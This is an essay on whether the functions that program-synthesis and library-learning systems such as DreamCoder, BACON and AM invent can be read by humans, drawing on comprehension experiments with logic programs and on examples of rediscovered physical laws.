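# Whether Machine-Invented Abstractions Stay Readable in Domains Humans Do Not Understand

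## What invented abstractions are and what it means to read one

Some machine-learning systems record what they learn as computer programs. People give the system a set of problems and a small set of basic operations called primitives, such as addition or taking the first item of a list. The system then searches for programs that solve the problems. Several such systems also extend the language they write in. When the same piece of code appears in many solutions, the system stores it as a new function with an arbitrary label, then uses it like a primitive. These added functions are called invented abstractions. A label such as "f17" doesn't describe what the function does and indicates at most that other functions came before it.

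Researchers in the field present readability as one of the main attractions of programs, because a person can open a program and read its text. In the best-known demonstrations, this was easier because the readers already knew the vector algebra and inverse-square laws that the systems produced. Suppose instead that a system has written programs for a set of measurements that people understand poorly. Most of the programs use a function called f17, they become impractically long without it, and no human has a word for what it computes. Could anyone understand f17 by reading its definition?

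A very small real case suggests that people can read an abstraction even when they have no word for it. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) introduces Stitch, a tool that looks for shared code, with a toy collection of three short programs. The best new function to extract from them, labelled fn0, takes two inputs, a and b, and returns 3 + (a × b). English has no noun for "three more than the product", but anyone who can do arithmetic can follow fn0 at sight. If an invented abstraction is hard to read, the cause must be the length of its definition, the layers of other inventions underneath it, or primitives that are themselves obscure.

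### Library learning

Library learning builds a growing library of invented abstractions by finding parts that recur across solved problems. Much of the later work builds on *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020). DreamCoder runs in cycles. In a waking phase, it searches for programs that solve the current problems. In one sleep phase, it compares those programs and adds their shared parts to the library, and in another it trains a neural network to guide the next search.

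One of their examples begins with two trivial list problems. One calls for a program that doubles every number in a list, so that [1 2 3] becomes [2 4 6]; the other calls for a program that subtracts one from every number. With only very basic primitives, DreamCoder finds correct but clumsy solutions. In plainer notation than the original, they run:

```
double(l)    = if l is empty, return the empty list;
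               otherwise put first(l) + first(l)
               in front of double(rest(l))

decrement(l) = if l is empty, return the empty list;
               otherwise put first(l) - 1
               in front of decrement(rest(l))
```

A person sees the common frame at once. A search for identical pieces of code would miss it, because the programs differ in the middle. DreamCoder therefore rewrites each program into equivalent forms before it compares them. In one rewriting of the doubling program, first(l) + first(l) turns into the small function "z goes to z + z", applied to first(l). In the matching rewriting of the other program, first(l) - 1 turns into "z goes to z - 1", applied to first(l). Everything outside the small function is now the same in both, and the system can cut it out, leaving the small function as an input:

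```
map(f, l) = if l is empty, return the empty list;
            otherwise put f(first(l))
            in front of map(f, rest(l))
```

The doubling program shrinks to map with "z + z", and the subtracting program to map with "z - 1". Programmers know this function well by the name "map". Finding it is hard because each program has about 10^14 rewritings within the limits that Ellis and colleagues set, and listing them one by one would take centuries. They instead represented all the rewritings together in a data structure of about a million nodes, which a computer can build in minutes.

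Many other fragments recur in those rewritings, so the system needs a rule for choosing among them, and the rule is compression. DreamCoder looks for the library L that minimises

$$-\log P(L) \;+\; \sum_{x}\, \min_{\rho}\, \big[-\log P(x \mid \rho)\,P(\rho \mid L)\big]$$

Here x runs over the solved problems, and ρ over the rewritings of the program that solved x. −log P(L) is the description length of the library, roughly the number of bits needed to write it down. P(ρ | L) is higher for programs that are short when written with L, so its negative logarithm is the description length of the program in the enlarged language. P(x | ρ) measures whether the program still solves the problem. When a problem consists of inputs and outputs, it is 1 if the program solves it and 0 if not. The best library minimizes the combined length of the library and the rewritten solutions.

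In the fn0 example, the three original programs take 25 symbols, on a rough count that ignores brackets and variable declarations. Each contains the pattern once, and writing "fn0" in place of the plus sign, the 3 and the multiplication sign saves two symbols each time, which leaves 19. The definition adds five, bringing the total to 24, a saving of one symbol. A fourth program with the same pattern would have raised the saving to three. Bowers and colleagues describe the general aim as maximising the size of the abstraction times the number of places where it applies. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula and shows that finding even the single best helper function is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the programs grow. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) describes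 how newer tools approach the search. Stitch guarantees that its abstractions are optimal, while other tools use known equalities to find shared patterns even when programs write the same thing in different ways.

The formula doesn't refer to a human reader. A function enters the library if it shortens the total, whether or not anybody could recognise it, and a function named in every textbook stays out if the solved problems don't use it. *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) applies the method to chord progressions with the same criterion, including a component in the model because it recurs and reduces the description length of the corpus. Engineers who want readable libraries have to add that requirement themselves. *ReLay* (2026), which learns libraries of layout code for analog chips, limits each abstraction to eight parameters for readability and admits it only if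 programs from at least three independent design groups use it. The second condition keeps the library close to habits that designers already share, which don't exist in a field without practitioners.

Compression can make abstractions easier to read, but it does not guarantee that people can read them. Short programs are easier to read than long ones, a part that keeps recurring is probably worth a concept, and people building patterns out of simpler ones also save reusable pieces (although Hernandez Cano and colleagues found that their participants chose pieces with future tasks in mind, which the usual objective does not capture). But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A definition that is short in a language with forty earlier inventions may be very long for a person who knows none of them.

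That person can replace the abstraction with its definition, then do the same with any unknown label in it, until only understood terms remain. This expansion always ends, because each abstraction is built from earlier ones, but the result is not always readable. DreamCoder's program for sorting a list takes five function calls in the learned language and reads roughly as "get the largest number, then the next largest, and so on". The same program takes 32 calls when written in the initial primitives, and Ellis and colleagues call that version cryptic.

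A neural representation lacks even this chain of definitions. In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) compare two kinds of learner on the toy problem of predicting who is happy from people's jobs and whether they enjoy lego. A logic learner might return the rule that anyone who builds lego for a living and enjoys it is happy. A neural network learns a table of numbers that weight the features, and in a network with several layers, many of those numbers weight intermediate features that emerged from training and that nobody chose. The network represents what it has learned about an input as a pattern of activity across its intermediate units. Ordinary training doesn't label these patterns, mark where one concept ends and the next begins, or define any of them in terms of simpler ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our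 Existing Vocabulary* that researchers have access to the network's exact computation, which is about as complete a program of its behaviour as one could hope for, but don't regard this as understanding it. This should also concern advocates of symbolic programs, because it means that a full definition in familiar operations can still be unreadable.

### Measuring readability

Ellis and colleagues describe the learned libraries as naturally interpretable, based on their own inspection of the code. Testing this claim requires a definition of readability under which an experiment could prove it wrong. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) supply one in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They work in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning whose systems learn logical rules from examples. The rules consist of predicates, which are properties or relations such as father(john,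 mary), and some systems invent new predicates and give them labels such as p1. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that traditional methods of predicate invention often produced predicates with no clear meaning, so the worry about f17 is an old one in this field.

Muggleton and colleagues modeled their test on school reading comprehension tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about what it states or implies. Their version replaces the passage with a logic program. Suppose p1(X, Y) holds if X is the father or mother of Y, and p(X, Y) holds if there is some Z for which p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y) both hold. The reader is told that John is the father of Mary and Mary is the mother of Harry, and is asked whether p(john, harry) holds. It does, and the reader can work that out either by noticing that p means "grandparent" or by just following the rules.

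The formal definitions separate these two routes. A symbol is public for a given group if every member has it as background knowledge, and private otherwise, so the same symbol can be public among physicists and private in a mixed audience. The comprehensibility of a definition for a group is the mean accuracy with which its members can classify new cases, drawn at random from the definition's domain, after studying the definition briefly and without seeing it again. Recognition is the mean proportion of times that people give the correct public name to a predicate shown under a private name. Naming time is the average time they study the program before giving a name. Textual complexity counts the predicate symbols, function symbols and variables in the definition, as a proxy for its description length.

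When humans have no word for an abstraction, recognition can't be measured because there is no correct public name to give. Comprehensibility can still be measured, since the definition determines which classifications are correct, but it may not remain high. Muggleton and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that people understand private symbols by mapping them to public ones they already have, in which case comprehensibility should rise with recognition. If that mapping were the only way to understand a symbol, people would fail to comprehend any abstraction they couldn't recognize. Muggleton and colleagues also hypothesized that textually simpler definitions are easier to comprehend. If so, the compression objective would tend to make abstractions easier for people to understand.

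Comprehensibility in this sense measures how well someone can use a rule, so a person who applies it by rote, without knowing what it is for, can score as well as someone who understands its purpose. Taking the definition away before the questions only partly guards against this, and in the first trial participants saw the definition again next to the first question.

Readability in the everyday sense also depends on whether the reader divides up the world along the same lines as the system. These measures leave that out, because they cover only recognising a known concept, working out an unfamiliar definition and attaching a name. A person could apply every definition in a library correctly and still find its divisions unnatural. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines mostly divide up the world differently. They picture human and machine concepts as two sets that overlap only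 partly, and they expect that even the concepts in the overlap would turn out to differ on careful inspection.

Muggleton and colleagues designed their measures to make an older proposal testable. In 1988 the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie set out three criteria for learning systems. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state its hypotheses in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion further requires the system to teach the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than people who study the data alone. Library learning meets the strong criterion almost automatically because its output is code. Testing the ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment in which one group of people studies a set of examples, another studies the program the system learned from those examples,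 and both classify new cases. The system passes if the group that studied the program does better.

Muggleton and colleagues reported the first such demonstration. King wants to hold automated scientists to the same standard, and would ask whether researchers taught by a system can solve problems they could not solve before. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that fluent explanations written by language models do not guarantee a pass. The criterion compares learning with the system's definition to learning from examples alone, so the system fails if people can already pick up the concept from examples, however clear the definition is. When the examples alone don't help people, a definition they only half follow may be enough to pass. Examples alone are likely to be of little help in a domain that nobody understands, so a pass there would be good evidence that the definition is useful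 and weaker evidence that anyone has understood it well.

### Degrees of novelty

Experiments and discoveries on readability come from domains that differ widely in how unfamiliar they are, and a result from one domain may not hold in another. Four degrees of novelty are enough to sort these domains.

An abstraction may be new only to the person reading it. Other people already have the concept and a word for it, but the page doesn't use the word or the reader never learned it. The mildest example is the predicate p1 in the grandparent program, which means "parent", a concept everyone knows. A stronger example is map for someone who has never programmed, since they probably lack the concept as well as the name.

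An invented abstraction may also have a known structure but new content. For example, Muggleton and colleagues moved the grandparent program into a fictitious chemistry. Father and mother became two reactions, q1 and q2, and family members became substances with names like aa and ab. "Grandparent" became "exothermic", a relation that holds between two substances if a chain of two reactions, each either q1 or q2, leads from one to the other. No chemist has this concept, because the chemistry is made up, but readers know its structure from family life.

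An abstraction may also be new to everyone but built from known primitives, as fn0 is. In a slightly richer case, DreamCoder inferred a pattern from text strings such as -00:16:05.9 and -00:19:52.9, then used it to generate -00:93:53.2, which is not a valid clock time. Ellis and colleagues write that people may find such a concept unfamiliar but can still learn it easily from a few examples. Both examples are tiny. A definition thousands of symbols long that rests on dozens of earlier inventions would be just as new, but the ease of reading fn0 is no reason to expect that anyone could read the longer definition.

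Finally, an abstraction may be new even in its primitives, so that expanding it ends in terms nobody understands. Library learning alone does not produce such abstractions, because people choose its primitives. They arise when the basic terms themselves come from training. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go-playing system built on neural networks, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked strange compared with how top human players usually play, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Some general concept may lie behind the move, a kind of pattern on the board that people had not thought of, but nobody has yet worked out what it is. The quantities that lead from the position to the move are not public, as the board and stones are. A program-writing system can have the same difficulty if some of its primitives are the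 outputs of a trained network, because its rules are then readable only down to those outputs.

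## Why rediscovered laws were easy to read

Suppose that a system has learned the following function and stored it under the label f9. In plain notation, it runs:

```
f9(a, b) = multiply the first number in a by the first number in b,
           the second by the second, and so on;
           then add up the products
```

Given the lists [1 2 3] and [4 5 6], f9 returns 4 + 10 + 18, or 32. Anyone who has studied physics will recognise f9 as the inner product, or dot product, of two vectors. The system provides a definition, and the reader matches it to a concept they remember, then adds the concept's name and whatever else they know about it, such as that the inner product is zero when two vectors are perpendicular, or that the inner product of a force and a displacement is the work done. A patient reader could derive the first fact from the definition with some geometry, but could not learn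 the second by studying the code, because nothing in it refers to forces or work.

The readers of rediscovered laws were in this position. They needed the definition only to identify the concept, and they already knew the rest.

### DreamCoder's physics and recursion experiments

DreamCoder built its own inner product in an experiment on physical laws. Ellis and colleagues took 60 laws and mathematical identities from "cheat sheets" for two American exams, the Advanced Placement tests in high schools and the entrance test for medical schools. *DreamCoder* reports that the system received numerical examples that obeyed each equation and had to find a program that fitted them. Its starting language contained arithmetic and a few general list functions, such as map and fold (which combines a list's items into one result, such as a sum), but no vectors, forces or laws.

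After eight cycles of waking and sleeping, the system had solved 93.3% of the tasks, or 56 of the 60, in the best of five runs. The mean was 84.3%, or about 51 tasks. Ellis and colleagues justify reporting the best run by arguing that someone who wants the best library would pick the run that solved the most tasks. EC2, an earlier system with a simpler way of finding shared code, solved 86.6% in the best of three runs and 81.1% on average. The small gap between the systems suggests that much of the success came from the tasks and primitives, which both systems shared.

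DreamCoder's library grew in an order that a physics teacher would find natural. The system first built inner products, vector sums and norms (vector lengths). It then used them to build an inverse-square schema, a pattern in which a quantity falls with the square of the distance, which it used to rediscover Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force. It also built a quadratic form that underlies the equations for a projectile's flight and for rotation over time.

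In a separate experiment, Ellis and colleagues removed map and fold. They gave DreamCoder a dozen primitives from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp: a conditional, two comparisons, addition, subtraction, the numbers 0 and 1, and five basic operations on lists. They also gave it the Y combinator, which allows a program to call itself. The system worked on 20 exercises like those in introductory computer science courses. It solved all of them after about five days on 64 processors, or roughly a year on a single one.

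DreamCoder invented fold, then its counterpart unfold, which builds a list from a starting value. It used these two to define the other recursive functions in its library, including map. Computer scientists already called this style "origami programming" and had a formal argument that fold and unfold are the most basic operations on data such as lists. EC2 found neither function. It built 14 less general functions, compared with DreamCoder's 11, and could not solve the harder exercises, which involved pairing up the items of two lists.

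### What the researchers supplied

Both libraries came from the problems people had chosen as well as from the primitives. Exam cheat sheets list equations that teachers consider worth memorising, and many of those equations share vectors and inverse squares, so a system that stores whatever recurs in its solutions will store those parts. The introductory exercises likewise come from a tradition in which map and fold are standard tools. DreamCoder still had to find the common parts, which is difficult, but people had put together collections whose common parts were familiar concepts.

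Ellis and colleagues also chose the variables. The examples for each law contained the quantities that belong in it, so the system never had to work out that gravitation depends on distance and not on colour. The researchers supplied vectors as lists of numbers, with the components already grouped. They describe learning data types, as opposed to functions, as an open problem.

The choice of units also made the laws easier to read. Newton's law gives the force between two masses as Gm₁m₂/r², and Coulomb's law gives the force between two charges as kq₁q₂/r². Ellis and colleagues expressed physical constants in Planck units, which by the usual convention set G and k to 1. Apart from the direction of the force, the two laws then have the same form, a product divided by a squared distance. A reader could tell whether the program was about planets or electric charges only from the title of the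 task, which a person wrote.

People also chose the names in DreamCoder's figures, and some routines were harder to name than others. In another experiment, the system learned to control a simulated pen from a collection of 160 images. Its library came to include routines for polygons, circles and spirals, which were the families of shapes in the collection. It also included two routines that surprised the researchers, who called them "s-curve" and "arc" and conceded that they "may be less interpretable". Both were still useful for many drawings. The researchers' remark is informal and covers only two functions, but it fits the suspicion that readability depends on familiarity and usefulness does not. The researchers could also run each routine and look at the picture, an aid that a reader would lack if the function returned a number with no known meaning.

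Ellis and colleagues don't present this as a defect. They argue that learning everything from almost nothing is unlikely to be the best route to artificial intelligence, and they recommend starting with the kinds of conceptual resources that humans have. This is sensible advice for building a readable system, but following it requires people to know which resources suit the domain.

### The same objection to BACON

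Critics raised these points decades earlier about BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the late 1970s. BACON searches for combinations of measurements that stay constant. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) reported that one version found forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law, two of Galileo's laws and Kepler's third law.

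Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The cube of D divided by the square of P is the same for every planet. The earliest version, BACON.1, could reach this with a very simple rule: if two quantities rise together, consider their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, consider their product. It received three made-up planets:

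| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON.1 computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant. A physicist can interpret the intermediate terms. For a circular orbit, D/P is proportional to the planet's speed, and D²/P to the area that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out per unit of time. BACON.1 had no such interpretation, and neither would a reader who had only the numbers.

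The philosopher of science Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that BACON's developers admitted to having contrived these three rows to fit the law exactly. The rows also fit another formula:

$$P = \tfrac{11}{60}D^2 + \tfrac{17}{12}D - \tfrac{6}{10}$$

A quadratic can fit any three points with different values of D exactly, so the data gave no reason to prefer Kepler's law. The program's rules favoured that law. A fourth planet at distance 16 would have distinguished between the two, since Kepler's law predicts a period of 64 and the quadratic predicts 69.

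BACON.3 did better on this count because it used six real planets. Its distances were close to Kepler's, but it replaced periods with a slope for each planet, calculated from the planet's changing angle around the Sun. The Earth's slope is 0.986, which is 360 degrees divided by the number of days in a year. Heeffer found no table of such slopes in the book where Kepler announced the law, and argues that the slopes already contain much of the relation the program was supposed to find. Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law in 1618, while looking for musical and geometrical proportions in the heavens.

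Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made a more general criticism. They complained that programs such as BACON start from representations that people have coded by hand, and so skip what they called high-level perception, the process of making sense of complex data at a conceptual level. Kepler had so many kinds of data available, open to so many interpretations, that choosing two clean columns was a large part of the discovery. In a passage reproduced in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, they accuse BACON's developers of inadvertent "20-20 hindsight" and describe the program's world as one of "hand-picked, pre-structured data". They also reject the defence that a separate module could prepare the data first, because they think perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle.

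BACON's result was easier to read because its readers already knew the law. They also knew what D and P stood for, since people had chosen and labelled the columns. In a domain that nobody understands, readers may not know which measurements belong together or whether a given column measures anything of interest.

Heeffer's other case, the law of refraction, shows how recognition can also serve as a filter. When light passes from air into water, it bends, and the sine of its angle in air divided by the sine of its angle in water is constant. BACON.4 found this relation after its developers told it to examine sines. For many centuries, however, the main source of data on refraction was a set of tables that Ptolemy compiled in the second century. Heeffer fitted curves to them and found that they match a quadratic perfectly. For air and water, with i for the angle in air and r for the angle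 in water, both in degrees, it comes to

$$r = 0.825\,i - \frac{i^2}{400}$$

The probable reason is that Ptolemy adjusted the measurements so that the steps between them shrank by a constant half degree, a common practice in ancient astronomy. A program that could fit such curves would have produced this formula from the historical data. The formula is as short and legible as the sine law, but it describes how somebody smoothed a table. Modern readers would reject it because they know the correct law. Without that knowledge, they could read every symbol and still mistake the formula for a law of nature.

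BACON's developers did not always claim to reproduce historical discoveries in detail. In *The Search for Regularity*, Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) describe their goal as developing methods sufficient for making such discoveries. They also state that the user tells BACON.6 which variables are independent and which are dependent, which values to try, and which forms a law may take.

Even with that help, the program could find something that was not among its inputs. In one demonstration, BACON.6 received the quantity of a gas N, its temperature T in degrees Celsius, its pressure P and its volume V. It varied the pressure first and found that 1/V was proportional to P. It then studied how the constant in that relation changed with temperature, and how the new constants changed with quantity. The numbers that it found at each level combine into

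$$PV = N(8.32\,T + 2271.4) = 8.32\,N\,(T + 273)$$

A reader who has studied chemistry will recognise 8.32 as approximately the gas constant and 273 as the number added to a Celsius temperature to get degrees above absolute zero. The program found absolute temperature from the data, although nobody had listed it among the variables. A reader who knew no thermodynamics would see 273 only as a number that made the equation fit the data.

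An experiment with people shows even more clearly that finding a formula is different from recognising it. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people data equivalent to Kepler's without telling them what the numbers measured. Four of them found Kepler's third law without knowing that it was about planets, and a fifth came close. Their search methods were similar to BACON's, which supports the developers' claim that BACON captures something about how people search for laws.

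### AM and the concepts that nobody recognised

AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis, is closer to library learning because it invented concepts as well as conjectures about them. By Lenat's account, it began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and related areas and defined about three hundred more in a couple of hours. Roughly half of the new concepts were well known in mathematics. One was equivalent to the natural numbers, and AM went on to explore elementary number theory. The other half had no familiar counterpart and would have been a better test of readability.

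Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider problem in artificial intelligence, where researchers built impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". If outsiders can't tell how AM arrived at the natural numbers, they can't tell how much of that result Lenat had built in.

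Lenat and John Seely Brown replied that much of AM's success came from Lisp, the language in which it represented its concepts. AM created new concepts by altering short Lisp definitions. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, a small change to a meaningful definition often produced another meaningful one. Their reply implies that the choice of primitives made familiar mathematics easy to reach. In *EURISKO*, Lenat traced AM's eventual failure to its inability to discover new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search.

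### A recent system that claims no prior physical knowledge

These questions also apply to current work. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that derives laws of mechanics from raw data, which the researchers say it does without prior physical knowledge. The system defines concepts, gives them labels such as C01 and C02, and uses them to express general laws. On average, it produces about 90 concepts and 50 laws, among which the researchers identify mass, energy and Newton's second law.

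The claim is true in the sense that nobody entered mass or energy into AI-Newton. But the researchers supplied 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, the standard equipment of a first course in mechanics. The system could observe coordinates, spring lengths and time. It could also take derivatives, and one or two derivatives of position give velocity and acceleration. It had gradients too, which physicists use to get from potential energy to force. It also had templates for "intrinsic" concepts, meaning properties that belong to an object itself, such as mass. BACON.6 already had methods for proposing intrinsic properties at least forty years ago.

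Someone who had never heard of mass would have considered different experiments and might not have included that template. The labels C01 and C02 are as uninformative as f17, and the named concepts became easy to read when the researchers matched them to physics they knew. To test whether AI-Newton's concepts are readable in general, a study could give physicists the definitions of those among the 90 that have no textbook name and ask them to classify new cases.

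### What rediscovery can establish

Researchers have good reasons to test a discovery system on known laws. Ellis and colleagues could check from the data alone whether a program fitted an equation, but to judge whether the library contained good concepts, they needed concepts that people had already found to be good. Fold and unfold provided that standard, and it distinguished DreamCoder from EC2. Without known answers, they could have counted the functions in each library and the tasks solved, but they could not have said that only one system had found the right basis.

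Rediscovery also shows that a search method can reach concepts that humans found useful without having them in its starting language. This wasn't obvious in advance, since the compression objective doesn't refer to human concepts. King defends BACON on similar grounds, arguing that it mattered because it broke part of scientific discovery down into explicit operations, not because of the laws themselves. The critics rightly emphasise the choice of data and variables, but that choice doesn't make the operations trivial.

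King also writes that no one has yet resolved the central challenge for systems such as AM, which is how a machine can change its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers did not explicitly specify. DreamCoder arguably meets part of this challenge, because no one wrote the inner product into it. But its designers gave it a set of tasks in which they knew the inner product would keep recurring.

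Rediscovery does not show that people would understand the same kind of definition if they did not already know the concept. A physicist who correctly explains f9 may be relying on the definition or on memory, and the explanation would look the same. The physicist's success with f9 also does not give a success rate for the whole library, because the library includes functions that match nothing the physicist knows. Some of the ease would remain without recognition, since a person who has never heard of vectors could still apply f9 by rote. To measure how much the definition contributes on its own, an experimenter has to find readers who do not know the concept, or disguise it from those who do.

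## Working out an unfamiliar abstraction from its definition

A reader who doesn't recognise an abstraction can still try to expand it. The sorting program in *DreamCoder*, which takes five function calls with the learned library instead of 32, shows how this works. The program's main component finds the nth largest number in a list. It lies four layers deep in the library and calls two earlier inventions, one that finds the largest number and one that picks out the items that pass a test. With arbitrary labels, a simplified version of these layers runs:

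```
f1(l, test) = the items of l that pass the test
f2(l)       = the item x of l for which
              f1(l, "is greater than x") is empty
f3(l, n)    = f2(f1(l, "is smaller than at least
              n - 1 items of l"))
f4(l)       = f3(l, 1), f3(l, 2), f3(l, 3), and so on
              for the length of l
```

The last line means little by itself, so the reader has to begin at the top with f1, which needs no explanation. An item with nothing greater than it is the largest, so f2 finds the largest number. f3 is harder and easiest to understand through an example. Given the list [7 2 9] and n = 2, f1 keeps 7 and 2, which are each smaller than at least one item, and drops 9, which isn't. f2 then picks 7, the second largest number in the original list. f3 therefore finds the nth largest number (if no number occurs twice), and f4 sorts the list from largest to smallest.

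At each layer, the reader replaced a definition with a short phrase, such as "the largest number", and used the phrase to read the next line. A reader could also expand f4 mechanically by pasting the text of f1 into f2, the result into f3, and so on until no invented labels remain. This takes no insight, but the text grows with each paste. Using short phrases avoids that growth, though the reader has to form and remember a new concept at each layer.

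The layers also speed up the machine's search. Once it had the library, DreamCoder found its sorting program in less than ten minutes. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would have taken more than 10^72 years.

### How fast expanded definitions grow

A program about family relations makes the growth easy to calculate. For their experiments, Muggleton and colleagues wrote a definition of "great-grandparent" that uses p1, the invented predicate for "parent". With "if" and "and" written out, it runs:

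```
p(X, Y)  if p1(X, V) and p1(V, W) and p1(W, Y)
p1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
p1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)
```

Without p1, the definition needs a separate rule for each combination of fathers and mothers that can link X to Y. X may be the father of the father of the father of Y, or the father of the father of the mother of Y, and so on. Each of the three links can be a father or a mother, so there are eight rules.

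By their measure of textual complexity, each of the eight rules in the version without p1 has 12 symbols (four predicate symbols and eight variables), for a total of 96. The version with p1 has 24 symbols, with 12 in the first rule and six in each of the other two.

Each additional generation doubles the number of rules in the version without p1. For an ancestor ten generations back, that version would need 1,024 rules and 33,792 symbols, while the version with p1 would need 45 symbols.

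Decimal notation saves space in the same way. Someone who had only the symbol 0 and a symbol for "the number after" would need a million and one symbols to write a million, which takes seven digits in ordinary notation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) uses this example to illustrate how each layer of a nested definition can be small, and therefore easy for a search to find, even when the fully expanded version is exponentially long.

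In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) studied Mathlib, a very large library of mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They compared the length of each entry as people wrote it with its length after expanding every reference down to primitives. The written length stays about the same however deep an entry lies in the library, while the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry, a result in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10^104 primitive terms.

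Nobody could read that entry in primitives, but people wrote it, and specialists understand it because they learned the layers underneath one at a time, usually over years. There may be many layers. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) measured how many definitions Lean may have to unfold, one inside another, to check an expression. Among about 54,000 ordinary definitions, the median was seven and the maximum was 60. The ten deepest all came from measure theory.

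Full expansion is therefore useless for reading a large library, even one written by humans. A machine's library is readable only if people can learn its abstractions layer by layer, as mathematicians do with their own. Mathematicians have textbooks and teachers to help them, which a newly invented library lacks.

### What a definition leaves out

Even a reader who works out every layer learns only what an abstraction computes. The definition of f3 determines which number it returns for any list, but it doesn't explain why f3 was worth storing. DreamCoder stored f3's counterpart because it shortened the solutions to other problems, which a reader can learn only from those solutions. Similarly, "father or mother" is a complete definition of p1, but someone who knew nothing else about parents wouldn't know why the concept is used so often in law and genetics.

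A reader can work out part of an abstraction's meaning by looking at where it is used. DreamCoder trained on 109 list problems and built a library of about 20 operations, so a patient reader could go through the solutions and see which ones use a given operation, such as f3. This works well if the reader understands the problems. If the problems are measurements that nobody understands, the reader will learn only that, say, f3 helps predict column 12 from column 5, which doesn't explain much.

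The other gap is in the primitives, where expansion ends. Expanding a definition produces understanding only if the reader understands its primitives. Suppose the great-grandparent program used the labels q1 and q2 instead of "father" and "mother". A reader could expand it completely and find that p holds when three links, each either q1 or q2, lead from X to Y. This is enough to determine which pairs satisfy p, but the reader still wouldn't know whether the program describes families, chemical reactions or railway connections. The problem is serious when the primitives are readings from an unfamiliar instrument, but it hardly arises in a library built from arithmetic, because people understand addition.

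### Private names and an invented predicate

Muggleton and colleagues used this substitution in the first of their two experiments. The participants were cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one course in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in. The researchers excluded nine who dropped out or mostly answered "don't know", leaving 78. Each student worked through definitions of grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, all labelled p.

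Some students saw definitions with the public names "father" and "mother", and others saw definitions with q1 and q2, and two-letter codes in place of people's names. Every student received two of the four definitions with the invented predicate p1 and two without it. The researchers asked some students to suggest a meaningful name for p before answering questions about it, and others to do so afterwards.

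There were seven questions about each concept. Five asked whether p holds for a particular pair, and two asked who could fill a gap, as in p(john, X). Someone who guessed every answer would get about three right.

Average scores were higher with public names for all four concepts, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather. Scores also rose with the ability to name the concept:

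| Concept | Mean score, correct name | Mean score, wrong name | Mean score, no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

On the first three concepts, students who gave a wrong name still got more than five answers out of seven right, well above guessing. They could evidently use a definition without identifying it correctly, although many of the wrong names were close, such as "grandfather" for grandparent. Muggleton and colleagues take the results as confirmation that comprehending a program means being able to give it a meaningful name, but the table supports a weaker conclusion.

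It is also unclear whether naming a concept helped students answer or whether the better students simply did both. The researchers could partly check this because they had decided who would name the concept first. Asking for a name at the start didn't raise scores in general. But in a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, about a third made notes, and some of these students named the predicates in their notes before answering, without being told to. They presumably expected this to make the questions easier.

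The results for "ancestor" show a limit of expansion. Its definition is recursive: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. Replacing "ancestor" with its definition brings the word back, so the reader can never finish expanding it and has to trace the rule through a particular family. "Ancestor" was the hardest of the four, even though its definition takes only 27 symbols with p1 and 30 without it by the measure used above. Students who gave it a wrong name did no better than guessing. Fatigue may have contributed, since "ancestor" always came last.

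The invented predicate made little difference. The researchers expected it to help most with great-grandparent, where it cuts the text to a quarter of its length. They found a benefit of about 1.6 points there, but only among students who saw private names and answered before naming, and that result was marginal (p = 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold). One possible reason is that the eight long rules follow an obvious pattern. A student who noticed that they cover every combination of father and mother had in effect invented "parent" without help.

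### The cost of a newly defined concept

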